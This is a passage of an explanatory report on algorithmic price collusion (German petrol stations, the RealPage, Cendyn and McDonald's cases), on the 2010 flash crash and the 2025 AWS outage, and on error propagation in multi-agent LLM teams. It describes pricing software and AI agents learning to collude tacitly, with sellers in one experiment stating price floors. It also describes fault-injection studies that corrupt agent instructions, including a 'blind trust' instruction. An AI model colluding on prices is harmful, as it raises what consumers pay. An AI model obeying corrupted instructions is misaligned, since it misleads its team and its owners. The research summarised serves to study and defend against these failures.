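Software can raise margins without weakening competition, for instance by predicting demand better or following wholesale prices more closely. A station with no competitors would also gain from these improvements. In the 2021 working paper, however, adopters that were alone in their postcode saw no significant change in average margins, and their highest prices fell. In the accepted version, the effect was also much stronger where stations had competitors.

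Places with two petrol stations provide a more direct test. If neither station adopts pricing software, two people compete. If one does, a person competes with a program, and the researchers found no change in margins. If both do, two programs compete, and the 2021 paper estimated that margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

The result for a single adopter also counts against the explanation that one seller's fast algorithm is enough to raise prices. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) describes how this can happen in a market with two sellers. The slower seller knows that its rival can undercut any price immediately, so it sees little point in cutting its own and accepts losing some customers. The faster seller then charges slightly less than the slower one, but still more than it would under strong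 competition. If this had been the main mechanism in Germany, margins should have risen in places with one adopter.

The stations' reactions to each other fit tacit collusion better. Once both had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Quick matching can deter price cuts, but a seller would also do it under ordinary competition to keep its customers, so it would be weak evidence of collusion if margins had not also risen.

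### The year before margins rose

According to the 2021 paper, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. If the software had come with better forecasts, or with a fixed rule to match every price cut, its effect should have appeared within weeks. We would expect a delay if the programs had to learn that undercutting is unprofitable, as the Q-learning sellers did in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. The delay is therefore the main evidence that the stations' software learned to collude without anyone designing it to.

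But even a station that changes its price ten times a day makes only about 3,650 decisions a year, far fewer than the simulated sellers needed. Commercial programs may need fewer because they train on past prices and sales before setting prices themselves. They may also use better methods than Q-learning, though suppliers disclose little about how the programs work.

People could also have caused the delay. Managers may have needed months to trust the software and stop correcting it, or the supplier may have changed the program in the meantime. Most adopters had changed their behaviour in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so for many places the data cover only about half a year of higher margins after the delay.

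The researchers also could not see which program each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. Two stations in the same town may therefore have been running the same program, perhaps with the same pricing patterns or even access to each other's data. Clark and Ershov call for competition authorities to survey who uses which software, because separate programs that learn to collude would need a different remedy from a single program that sets both prices.

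### Rents and pooled data

In the American rent cases, tenants and the government knew that the software came from RealPage, a Texas company. The software recommends rents to the owners and managers of apartment buildings. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage in 2022 and 2023, and the Justice Department and several states sued in August 2024. The government plaintiffs alleged that landlords who should have competed for tenants gave RealPage current, non-public details of their leases, and that the software used these to recommend rents to all of them. They also objected to features that limited rent cuts.

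Pooled data could help landlords keep rents high by revealing discounts that advertised rents don't show. Without it, a landlord can quietly offer a discount, and its neighbours may notice only when their own flats stay empty. Software with data on every signed lease can account for the discount immediately. If landlords also expect each other to follow the software's recommendations, each has less reason to fear that a neighbour will undercut it. However, the same data could help a landlord see that demand is weak and lower the rent sooner. Calder-Wang and Kim studied the American apartment market and found evidence of both harmful and beneficial effects on competition.

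RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' non-public data when its software calculates a rent. It could still train its models on such data if the data were at least 12 months old. It also agreed to remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

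PYMNTS, a business news site, summarises an analysis in which lawyers at Paul Weiss highlight this distinction between training a model and recommending a price. A model can learn from year-old leases how rents vary with the season or the size of a flat. But it can learn very little from them about what the building next door is charging this week, which a landlord would need to know to respond to a discount.

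Because RealPage settled, the government never had to prove at a trial that the landlords had agreed with each other or that the software had raised rents. It also never had to prove its claims against Agri Stats, which allegedly circulated detailed, recent figures on prices, sales and output among competing meat processors. Kelley Drye's *McDonald’s AI Pricing Lawsuit Highlights Growing Antitrust Risk* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, reports that Agri Stats settled in May 2026, just before the trial. The company must stop sharing recent, detailed pricing and sales data exclusively among competitors, let any buyer purchase its reports, and submit to monitoring. The case did not involve AI, but the alleged harm depended on the same kind of data sharing as in the RealPage case.

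### Two rulings on hotel software

Courts have examined shared software more closely in two cases against Cendyn, whose software recommends room rates to casino-hotels. Guests sued hotels in Las Vegas in *Gibson v. Cendyn* and hotels in Atlantic City in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*. Trial judges dismissed both cases at the outset. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only whether they plausibly amount to a violation. The appeals went to different federal courts, the Ninth Circuit for the Las Vegas case and the Third Circuit for the Atlantic City case.

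| | *Gibson v. Cendyn* | *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars* |
|---|---|---|
| Data behind the recommendations | No claim that the hotels exchanged confidential data | Guests claim that the software combined the hotels' live, non-public prices and occupancy |
| Freedom to charge another price | The hotels had no duty to charge the recommended rate | The hotels could override the rate, but guests claim that they accepted it 90% of the time |
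| Agreement that the guests relied on | On appeal, each hotel's separate licence with Cendyn | A common plan among the hotels to follow Cendyn's rates |
| Latest ruling | The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in April 2026 | The Third Circuit reversed the dismissal in July 2026, so the case continues |

Morgan Lewis' *Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) identifies two gaps in the Las Vegas case: the guests had not alleged an exchange of confidential information, and the licences did not oblige a hotel to charge any particular rate. Competitors are allowed to buy the same product.

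The Atlantic City guests alleged what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Cendyn is the hub, each hotel is a spoke, and an agreement among the hotels forms the rim. Without that agreement, there are only separate contracts between a supplier and its customers. The trial judge had found no rim, partly because the hotels had adopted the software at different times over 14 years. The Third Circuit said in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026) that the timing was not decisive, because the guests were complaining about how the hotels used the software from 2018 onwards, not when each had bought it.

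Prices that move together do not prove an agreement, since each hotel might have raised its rates for its own reasons. The guests therefore had to point to other signs of an agreement. They claimed that each hotel knew its competitors were supplying live data and receiving recommendations based on everyone's data. They also claimed that Cendyn discouraged hotels from overriding its recommendations by reserving overrides for extreme circumstances and scoring hotels on how often they used them. A Cendyn executive had publicly advised hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" on price.

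The judges gave particular weight to the economics of casinos. A casino-hotel has an extra reason to fill its rooms because guests gamble, so it would be expected to cut its rates when occupancy falls. The guests said the hotels instead let 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion.

Other explanations are possible, though. American consumer prices rose by about 14% between 2019 and 2022, which would account for more than half of the increase. Official reports cited in the opinion put the casinos' share of total revenue at about 72% in the 2017 report and 55% in the 2019 report, while the share from rooms grew from 11% to 19%. If rooms had become a more important business, a hotel might have wanted to charge more for them whatever its competitors did. But higher room rates would also help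 produce such a shift, so these figures are inconclusive. One of the hotels, the Hard Rock, did not fit the pattern. Its prices showed no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose.

The hotels also argued that they couldn't have fixed prices because their staff always made the final decision. The Third Circuit rejected this for the purposes of the appeal. Under earlier Supreme Court rulings, competitors who agree on a price have fixed it, even if they don't always stick to it. Hotels that routinely ignored the recommendations would have had a better defence than hotels that accepted nine out of ten.

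The court borrowed a comparison from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, to decide what kind of software is suspect. If a man named Bob isn't allowed to collect confidential pricing plans from every company in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either. The International Center for Law & Economics had warned the court that the guests' argument could make it illegal for petrol stations to use the same formulas in a spreadsheet. The judges answered that users of identical spreadsheets don't send each other their confidential data.

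Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the Third Circuit as the first federal appeal court to let claims of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a possible conflict with the Ninth Circuit that could bring the issue to the Supreme Court. The two rulings are easier to reconcile than that suggests, because the Ninth Circuit said its analysis might change if a supplier shared competitors' confidential data. Holland & Knight (2026) also treat pooled sensitive data as the dividing line. The Atlantic City guests still have to prove that Cendyn pooled the data. The Third Circuit explicitly drew no conclusion about how the software works, and noted that the guests will face a higher burden at the next stage.

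### The complaints against McDonald's

In *Thomas v. McDonald's USA*, a proposed class action filed in Chicago on 2 October 2026, a customer similarly accuses McDonald's and its franchisees of coordinating menu prices through a machine-learning system. About 95% of the chain's American restaurants belong to franchisees, which are separate businesses that can compete with each other for customers.

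According to the National Law Review, the complaint alleges that McDonald's receives franchisees' sales data and that its system recommends a price for each item at each restaurant. Relying on press reports, the complaint describes a "30% rule", under which the system may recommend a higher price for an item once at least 30% of restaurants have recently raised theirs. It also claims that McDonald's follows up when franchisees depart from the recommendations, and that this can affect owners who want to renew their franchise or expand.

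If the rule exists and there is no matching rule for price cuts, it could turn a limited price rise into a general one. The first restaurants to raise a price would trigger recommendations to the others, and each restaurant that followed would keep the share above 30%. But if the first restaurants were all responding to the same increase in the cost of beef, the others would probably have raised their prices anyway.

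McDonald's denies the claims. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that franchisees, not AI, set the prices, and that the optional tools "do not automate, coordinate or fix pricing in any way". On 15 October another customer filed *Rossi v. McDonald's Corporation*, which adds the consulting firm Deloitte as a defendant and alleges that the firm operated the part of the system franchisees used. No court has tested either complaint.

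Even if the plaintiffs prove how the system works, they may not win. A company that owned all its restaurants could lawfully set every price, and the law gives franchisors considerable room to guide the businesses that use their name. The court may therefore weigh the system's benefits against its harms, whereas it would condemn a pricing agreement between unrelated restaurants outright. Competition from other burger chains would also limit how much McDonald's restaurants could gain from coordinating their prices.

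### High prices without an agreement

All these American cases depend on finding an agreement, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits only contracts, combinations and conspiracies. Suppose two petrol stations in an American town each buy separate software that uses only public prices. Over a year, both programs learn to match every cut, and margins rise by 40%. Drivers pay as much as they would to a cartel, but nobody has agreed to anything, so the stations have probably not violated Section 1. Clark and Ershov write that adopting such software independently would not violate the competition statutes of most other jurisdictions either.

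There are reasons for this gap in the law. A seller that expects its rival to match any price cut may sensibly decide not to make one, and it is hard to see what a court should order it to do instead. It is also hard to show that a high price comes from collusion rather than high costs or strong demand. When people collude, the rule they follow is in their heads, so investigators look for messages and meetings.

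Clark and Ershov point out that a program's pricing rule is in its code. Authorities could forbid rules that make collusion more likely, or test a program in simulated markets and flag it if it punishes price cuts. Such a test could wrongly flag a program that matches a rival's low price simply to compete. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested that if the evidence became stronger, a company suspected of an infringement might have to prove that its algorithm had not contributed to it, and the law might extend to the firms that supply the expertise.

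American enforcers have so far tried to broaden what counts as an agreement. In a March 2025 court filing in a case about health insurance payments, the Justice Department argued that sharing information through an algorithm's supplier can have the same effects as exchanging it directly. It also holds that using a common algorithm can amount to joint action even if the algorithm only recommends a starting price. More recently, Daniel Glad, a senior official in the department's antitrust division, warned in remarks quoted by Kelley Drye that competitors could face criminal prosecution if they use the same tool and understand that it will use their confidential data to set each other's prices. Courts may not accept these positions.

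Since December 2025, New York State has forbidden landlords to set rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses data from several owners. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and prohibits coercing anyone to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to present facts that tend to rule out independent action. Both laws target shared software, so neither clearly covers two petrol stations whose separate programs learned to keep prices up.

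### What carries over to autonomous agents

The German stations are the closest of these cases to AI agents acting alone, because the software's suppliers say most of their customers let it set prices without human intervention. But petrol is an unusually favourable market for collusion. Every station sells nearly the same product, only a few compete in any one place, and everyone can see a price change within minutes. An agent that negotiates a private contract has much less information about its rivals' actions, so the German result is weak evidence of how it would behave.

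The evidence from rents, hotels and restaurants applies less well to AI agents, because people made most of the important choices. Executives bought the software and, according to the plaintiffs, knew that competitors were contributing data. Staff accepted the recommendations, in some cases under pressure from the supplier. Without the executives' knowledge and the staff's decisions, much of the plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement would disappear, even if customers paid the same prices.

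Language-model agents often share a supplier too, because many run on the same few models. Two shops do not learn each other's costs or sales just because their agents run on the same model, and under the reasoning in *Gibson* sharing a model would be no more suspect than using the same spreadsheet program. The shared model could still lead both agents to choose the same high price. A company would be much closer to Bob if it sold one pricing agent to competing shops and let it carry information from one client to the next.

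Agents that write to each other might be easier to catch colluding. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment stated their price floors in messages, and plaintiffs rarely have such direct evidence. But the Third Circuit describes an agreement as a meeting of minds or a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Neither hotel case required a court to decide whether an agent's messages could count as such a commitment by an owner who had never read them.

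## Cascades among simpler automated systems: the 2010 flash crash and the 2025 Amazon cloud outage

People often cite two large cascades as precedents for failures among AI agents, though neither involved agents built on language models. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in a market where fairly simple programs did much of the trading. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in one database service disrupted Amazon's cloud business for about fourteen and a half hours. Both cascades are unusually well documented, because American regulators could trace trades to individual accounts and Amazon published a detailed report on the outage.

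### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract traded electronically in Chicago. Its value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One contract was then worth about $50,000. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall. Bad economic news from Europe had worried investors all day, and buyers were becoming scarce.

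The main official account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators for futures and shares. At 2:32 p.m. New York time that day, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The company had set the program to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale would finish. The sale took about 20 minutes. Within the previous 12 months, the company had needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts using a mixture of manual trading and programs that also factored in price and time.

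The rule used trading volume to gauge how much more the market could absorb, but volume measures how often contracts change hands, not how many people want to keep them. Suppose 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, although no new buyer has appeared.

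Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and rarely hold a position for long. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used exchange records to classify over 15,000 accounts by how they traded. The 16 accounts in their high-frequency group never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. But as prices fell, investors reducing their holdings sold about 34,000 more contracts than were bought by investors who meant to keep them.

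Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, absorbed most of the excess selling. They bought the cheap futures while selling shares, or units in SPY, a fund that follows the same index. This spread the selling from Chicago to the share markets.

The fall steepened at about 2:41, as high-frequency traders sold roughly 2,000 contracts they had accumulated. According to the CFTC and SEC, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, nearly half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By 2:45:28, outstanding offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, worth $1.9 billion.

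At that moment the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the drop.

The pause did not cover individual shares, and some of them kept falling. Many trading firms had stopped their own systems because prices were moving so strangely, which left few buyers for the orders still arriving. Accenture's shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49, and at $39.51 by 2:50. One trade in Apple took place at almost $100,000 a share. These extreme prices came from placeholder quotes that dealers had not expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges later cancelled them. At the lowest point, broad share indexes were 9–10% below their opening level,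 and shares had briefly lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value.

The high-frequency traders seem to have behaved as usual during the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between the traders' holdings and prices did not change significantly while the market fell. The traders kept their positions small and sold quickly, as they had on the three previous days. Someone testing one of their programs on an ordinary day would have seen much the same behaviour and no crash. However, the researchers could not test cause and effect, and their data left out orders that never led to a trade.

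### How one forced sale triggers the next

Falling prices can force sales through stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a chosen level. Suppose a share costs $100 and five investors, A to E, each own 1,000 shares, with stop-loss orders at $98, $96, $94, $92 and $90 respectively. Buyers are scarce, so each sale of 1,000 shares lowers the price by $2.50. Then an outsider's sale lowers the price to $98.

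| Seller | Price that triggers the sale | Price after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | None | $98.00 |
| A | $98 | $95.50 |
| B | $96 | $93.00 |
| C | $94 | $90.50 |
| D | $92 | $88.00 |
| E | $90 | $85.50 |

The price falls by $14.50, of which the outsider caused only $2. If there were more buyers and each sale lowered the price by $1.50, A's sale would take it to $96.50, which is above B's trigger, so the cascade would stop there. Whether the same stop-loss orders produce a cascade depends on whether each sale moves the price by at least $2, the gap between one trigger and the next.

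A pause in trading can stop the chain of sales. Suppose the exchange halts trading before any sale that would push the price below $95. A sells as before, but B's order triggers the halt. If buyers arrive during the halt and offer $97 for at least 1,000 shares, B sells at $97, and C, D and E do not sell. If no buyers arrive, the same sales happen a little later.

### The dispute over the cause

The official report blamed the large sale and the way Waddell & Reed carried it out, in a market already under strain. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

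Five years later the American government named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. He had been spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel so that other traders would misjudge supply and demand. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a court order in which he admitted this. On the day of the crash, one of his programs kept $170 million to more than $200 million of sell orders in the E-mini market, 20–29% of all sell orders there, and changed them over 81,000 times to keep them from being filled. Sarao agreed to pay more than $38 million for manipulation over several years.

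The order found that he contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders, which is a weaker claim than saying the crash would not have happened without him. His program's orders were gone by 2:40, just before the steepest fall.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, tested the case against Sarao with records of orders as well as completed trades. He usually kept his fake orders at least three or four price steps from the best available price. On the days they examined, order imbalances that far away had almost no effect on later prices. They concluded that he was very unlikely to have caused the crash and that the official explanation fitted the data. They could not rule out that some trading programs had reacted to his orders, because no outsider knows exactly how those programs worked.

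Menkveld and Yueshen offer another explanation in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. They argue that arbitrage between trading venues broke down before prices collapsed, so a seller in one venue could reach only the buyers there. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that Waddell & Reed sold most of its contracts after the breakdown, when futures were more than 1% cheaper than the equivalent fund. He estimates that this cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, and calls it a victim of the crash. But the company could also have been a cause, since its program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause.

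CME Group (2015), which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, said that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, which is also hard to reconcile with an official report whose account of the crash starts with a sale of futures.

Even the effect of the five-second pause is disputed. According to FIA, a futures industry association, CFTC staff said the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal afterwards. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that a public feed of SPY trades had fallen increasingly behind during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label late trades as late, and prices recovered immediately. Their preliminary explanation is that traders might have left because they could not trust the feed and returned once late trades were labelled.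 The labelling began so soon after the pause that timing alone cannot separate the two explanations.

### Warnings about AI traders that act alike

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and react alike under stress, making shocks worse. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together national financial authorities, said their monitoring of AI use was still at an early stage. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the British parliament called for stress tests of an AI-driven market shock. These bodies were warning about a possible scenario, and none reported a crash that AI traders had caused. Simulated traders have learned to avoid competing with each other, but that is evidence about collusion rather than panic selling.

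The stop-loss example shows why similarity could matter. When each sale lowered the price by only $1.50, the cascade stopped at $96.50 after A's sale because the investors had different triggers. If all five had followed the same model's advice to sell at $98, they would have sold 5,000 shares together and pushed the price to $90.50, without any sale needing to trigger another.

During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, different kinds of traders still took opposite sides. Arbitrageurs bought futures that others were desperate to sell, although this spread the selling pressure to shares. AI traders would be more dangerous if they removed that variety, but using the same model would not necessarily make them trade alike. A pension fund investing for decades and a day trader investing for an afternoon could use the same model and still want opposite trades. Regulators would therefore need to know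 how firms instruct their models as well as which models they use.

### How Amazon deleted its own database's address

The October 2025 outage began with a conflict between two copies of the same program, neither of which had information about the other's mistake. Both copies maintained the address of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon Web Services (AWS) products depend on. Software finds DynamoDB through DNS, the directory that translates internet names into numerical addresses.

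DynamoDB runs on a huge, changing fleet of machines, so AWS automates its directory entries. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans. They run independently in separate groups of data centres so that updates can continue if one fails.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes what went wrong in its Northern Virginia region late on 19 October:

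1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but it ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them to every entry.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and that check was now out of date.
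4. The fast Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted plans much older than its own, including the one that the slow Enactor had just put into use.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, every address disappeared from the entry. Software that looked up the name could no longer find DynamoDB's machines, although the machines themselves had not failed. Deleting the active plan had also prevented any Enactor from applying another, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

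AWS calls this a latent defect, so not every part worked correctly. But testing one Enactor by itself could not have revealed the fault, which could appear only when two Enactors worked on the same entry at different speeds. The slow Enactor made the same kind of error as the hypothetical purchasing agent that checked its spending limit only once. Checking again at the moment of the change would have prevented both errors.

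### Why repairing the address was not enough

Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m., and customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage affected most services in the region, which is AWS's most popular. Many took far longer to recover than DynamoDB.

| Service | Use | Cause of the trouble | Disruption, Pacific time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Database | Its directory entry was empty | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. |
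| EC2 | Rented virtual servers | Checks on the physical servers depended on DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m. to 1:50 p.m. |
| Network Load Balancer | Spreads traffic across servers | New EC2 servers received their network settings late | 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. |
| Lambda | Runs customers' code on demand | It needed DynamoDB, then lost servers when load-balancer checks failed | 11:51 p.m. to 2:15 p.m. |

EC2 shows why the recovery was slow. Its management software holds a lease on each physical server and renews it through regular checks. Without a valid lease, the software cannot start new virtual servers on that machine, although those already running are unaffected. The checks failed while DynamoDB was unreachable, so leases across the region gradually expired. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue,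 a state AWS calls congestive collapse.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the software can renew 100 leases a minute, divides its effort equally among all waiting requests and drops any request after 10 minutes. If 500 requests are waiting, they all succeed within 5 minutes. If 5,000 are waiting, each would need 50 minutes, so the software drops them all after 10 and starts again, working at full capacity without completing any. Admitting only 500 requests at a time would clear the whole queue in 50 minutes.

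AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers began restricting incoming work and restarting the management machines, and by 5:28 they had renewed every lease. New virtual servers then started, but a backlog delayed their network settings, so many could not communicate properly until 10:36.

The delay caused a safety mechanism in the load balancer to prolong an outage that had begun with a lost address. The mechanism regularly tests machines and stops sending traffic to any that fail. Servers without their network settings sometimes failed the test, so the mechanism repeatedly removed healthy machines and put them back when they passed. The extra work slowed the tests and led the system to take whole groups of machines out of service. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic removal, which resolved the connection errors.

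### Circuit breakers, rate limits and isolation

A circuit breaker stops activity when a measurement passes a set limit. The Chicago exchange's version paused trading when a chain of stop-loss orders would otherwise have moved the E-mini's price by more than 6 index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then held an auction to find a new starting price.

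An online marketplace could do much the same for AI agents, because it can see every deal and block all of them at once. This is harder elsewhere. A company could halt its agents if they suddenly spent too much or deleted too many files, but no single price shows when a group of agents doing varied office work is in trouble. The halt may also come too late. Exchanges could cancel the absurd share trades of 6 May, but a leaked payroll file cannot be made secret again. Stopping an agent halfway through a task could also leave its work in an unusable state, as deleting the active plan did at AWS. A halt may not help if only some participants stop. When individual trading firms switched off their systems in 2010, they took buyers out of the market.

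Rate limits restrict how much a program can do in a given time. They should be easier to apply to AI agents, because agents act through tools, and a tool's operator can refuse excess requests whatever the agent's reasons. The limit has to depend on the right quantity, though. Waddell & Reed's 9% rule was a kind of rate limit, but it allowed faster selling as trading volume rose. AWS plans to do the opposite in EC2 by admitting less work when the queue grows. An owner who could start a hundred copies of an agent would also easily get around a limit on each agent, so a shared service needs to limit each owner as well to stop agents from flooding its job queue.

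AWS also plans to limit how much capacity the load balancer can remove when health checks fail. A similar limit would suit an agent that looks for faulty machines or suspicious accounts. The agent might be allowed to shut down a few by itself but need a person's approval for more.

Isolation means dividing a system so that a fault in one part cannot reach the rest. AWS divides its cloud into regions, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them during the outage. But the regions were not fully separate. For about an hour and a half, customers of the data-analysis service Redshift in every region could not run queries with a common type of login, because Redshift looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia. The three Enactors were also separate from one another, but they all changed the same directory.

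For AI agents, isolation would mean separate accounts, files and network access. This could stop a bad instruction from passing between them, but it would not prevent correlated failures. A general-purpose agent is also harder to isolate than a trading program that can only submit orders, because an agent that can write and run code may find a connection its owner overlooked. Isolation also has drawbacks even when it works. If Menkveld and Yueshen are right, the 2010 crash was worse because the markets had become disconnected, leaving sellers in one market unable to reach buyers in another.

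## Errors that pass through teams of language-model agents

Developers often split a long job among several language-model agents. One may plan, another write the code and a third review it, each working from text that another agent wrote. If a job has ten steps that depend on each other, and each succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To complete nine jobs in ten, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

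This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. It applies equally to one agent that does all ten steps. A team adds handovers, where information can get lost, but it also gives other agents a chance to notice mistakes. If a check after each step corrected four errors in five, each step would fail 1% of the time, and the job would succeed about 90% of the time.

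Extra checkers add less if they share blind spots, as with the two reviewing agents in the first section. Three checkers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 0.1% if their misses were independent, but 10% if their misses were identical. Even partial overlap removes much of the benefit. If half of each checker's misses (5% of all errors) were errors that no checker could catch, and the other misses were independent, three checkers would together miss just over 5% of errors, and a hundred would still miss 5%.

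### Failures in benchmark runs

Much of the later research on team failures uses a classification from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The paper's dataset contains more than 1,600 traces, or step-by-step records of what agents wrote and did, from seven multi-agent systems. These included ChatDev and MetaGPT, whose agents play roles in a software company, and general assistants such as Magentic-One. The agents worked on benchmark tasks, including programming and mathematics problems.

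Human experts studied 150 of the traces closely and identified 14 kinds of failure. Their agreement on the labels was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). A language model then labelled the larger collection.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | A little over 40% | An agent disobeys the task specification, repeats a step or loses the conversation history |
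| Misalignment between agents | Roughly a third | An agent doesn't ask for clarification, or ignores what another agent told it |
| Task verification | Under a quarter | No agent checks the output properly before the team hands it in |

A single agent can also disobey a specification or repeat a step, so many of the failures in the largest category can occur without a team. The middle category is the clearest evidence of trouble between agents. Meiklejohn (2026) argues in a review of this literature, *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, that failures in this category are the hardest to fix by rewriting instructions.

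Cemri and colleagues tried to fix the failures by rewriting the agents' instructions and by restructuring the team so that work went back for review until a senior agent approved it. On one set of programming tasks, the new structure raised ChatDev's success rate from 25% to about 41%, but most tasks still failed. The researchers concluded that the failures need more complex solutions.

Depending on the system, between 41% and 87% of runs failed. These were benchmark runs, although some writers have repeated the figures as production data. The figures also don't separate the effects of teamwork from those of hard tasks and weak models. Some failures were much simpler than a misunderstanding between agents. *MASLab* (2025) examined the wrong outputs of a team system called AgentVerse when it ran on Qwen-2.5-14B, a small model. On two of three benchmarks, more than half of the wrong outputs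 occurred because an agent had not used the required format, so the team never reached a final answer. A better model or stricter software could remove most errors of that kind.

Each of the seven systems also had a single owner, and its agents shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that some of the 14 failures, such as a lost conversation history, cannot occur in the same form when each agent keeps its own records. Other failures take their place. For instance, an agent may never discover that another owner's agent has an ability it needs.

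### Faults planted on purpose

Labelling failed runs afterwards gives limited evidence of how an error spread. Engineers who want to trace an error often introduce it themselves, a method called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a running system.

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 types of fault in three team designs. They changed agents' starting instructions, rewrote one agent's output before the next agent received it, or redirected and duplicated messages without changing the text. A rewritten output might contain a plausible but false claim, leave out the word "likely" or swap two map coordinates. One changed instruction, which they call blind trust, told an agent to accept everything from a particular teammate as true.

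A program that crashes usually produces an error message, but a false sentence doesn't, because it is still valid input for the next agent. The team's structure therefore mattered a great deal. Designs that sent work back for correction neutralised more than 40% of the faults that made a linear workflow collapse. Those faults were the most damaging ones, so sending work back is useful protection, but many of them still got through.

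Stronger models handled errors of meaning better than weaker ones, but corrupted instructions misled them more easily because they followed instructions more strictly. This result depends partly on what counts as a failure. An agent instructed to trust a colleague completely is following its instructions when it does so. In another case, the researchers asked for a 10% discount on orders over $100, with the discount never to exceed $5, and treated this as a contradiction. A programmer could reasonably read the $5 as a cap and take $5 off every such order.

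*From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a single error in the first agent's instructions and recorded what share of the team had adopted it after each message. In workflows arranged as a chain, the share rose in steps as each agent passed its work to the next. In denser networks, an agent can receive the same error from several others, which makes it more likely to adopt the error. For example, if each of three agents independently has a 30% chance of passing the error to a fourth, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

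Both studies measure what happens once a fault exists, but not how often agents make such mistakes on their own. An error written into an agent's instructions is also probably harder to correct than one the agent makes by accident.

### What the 17-fold amplification figure measures

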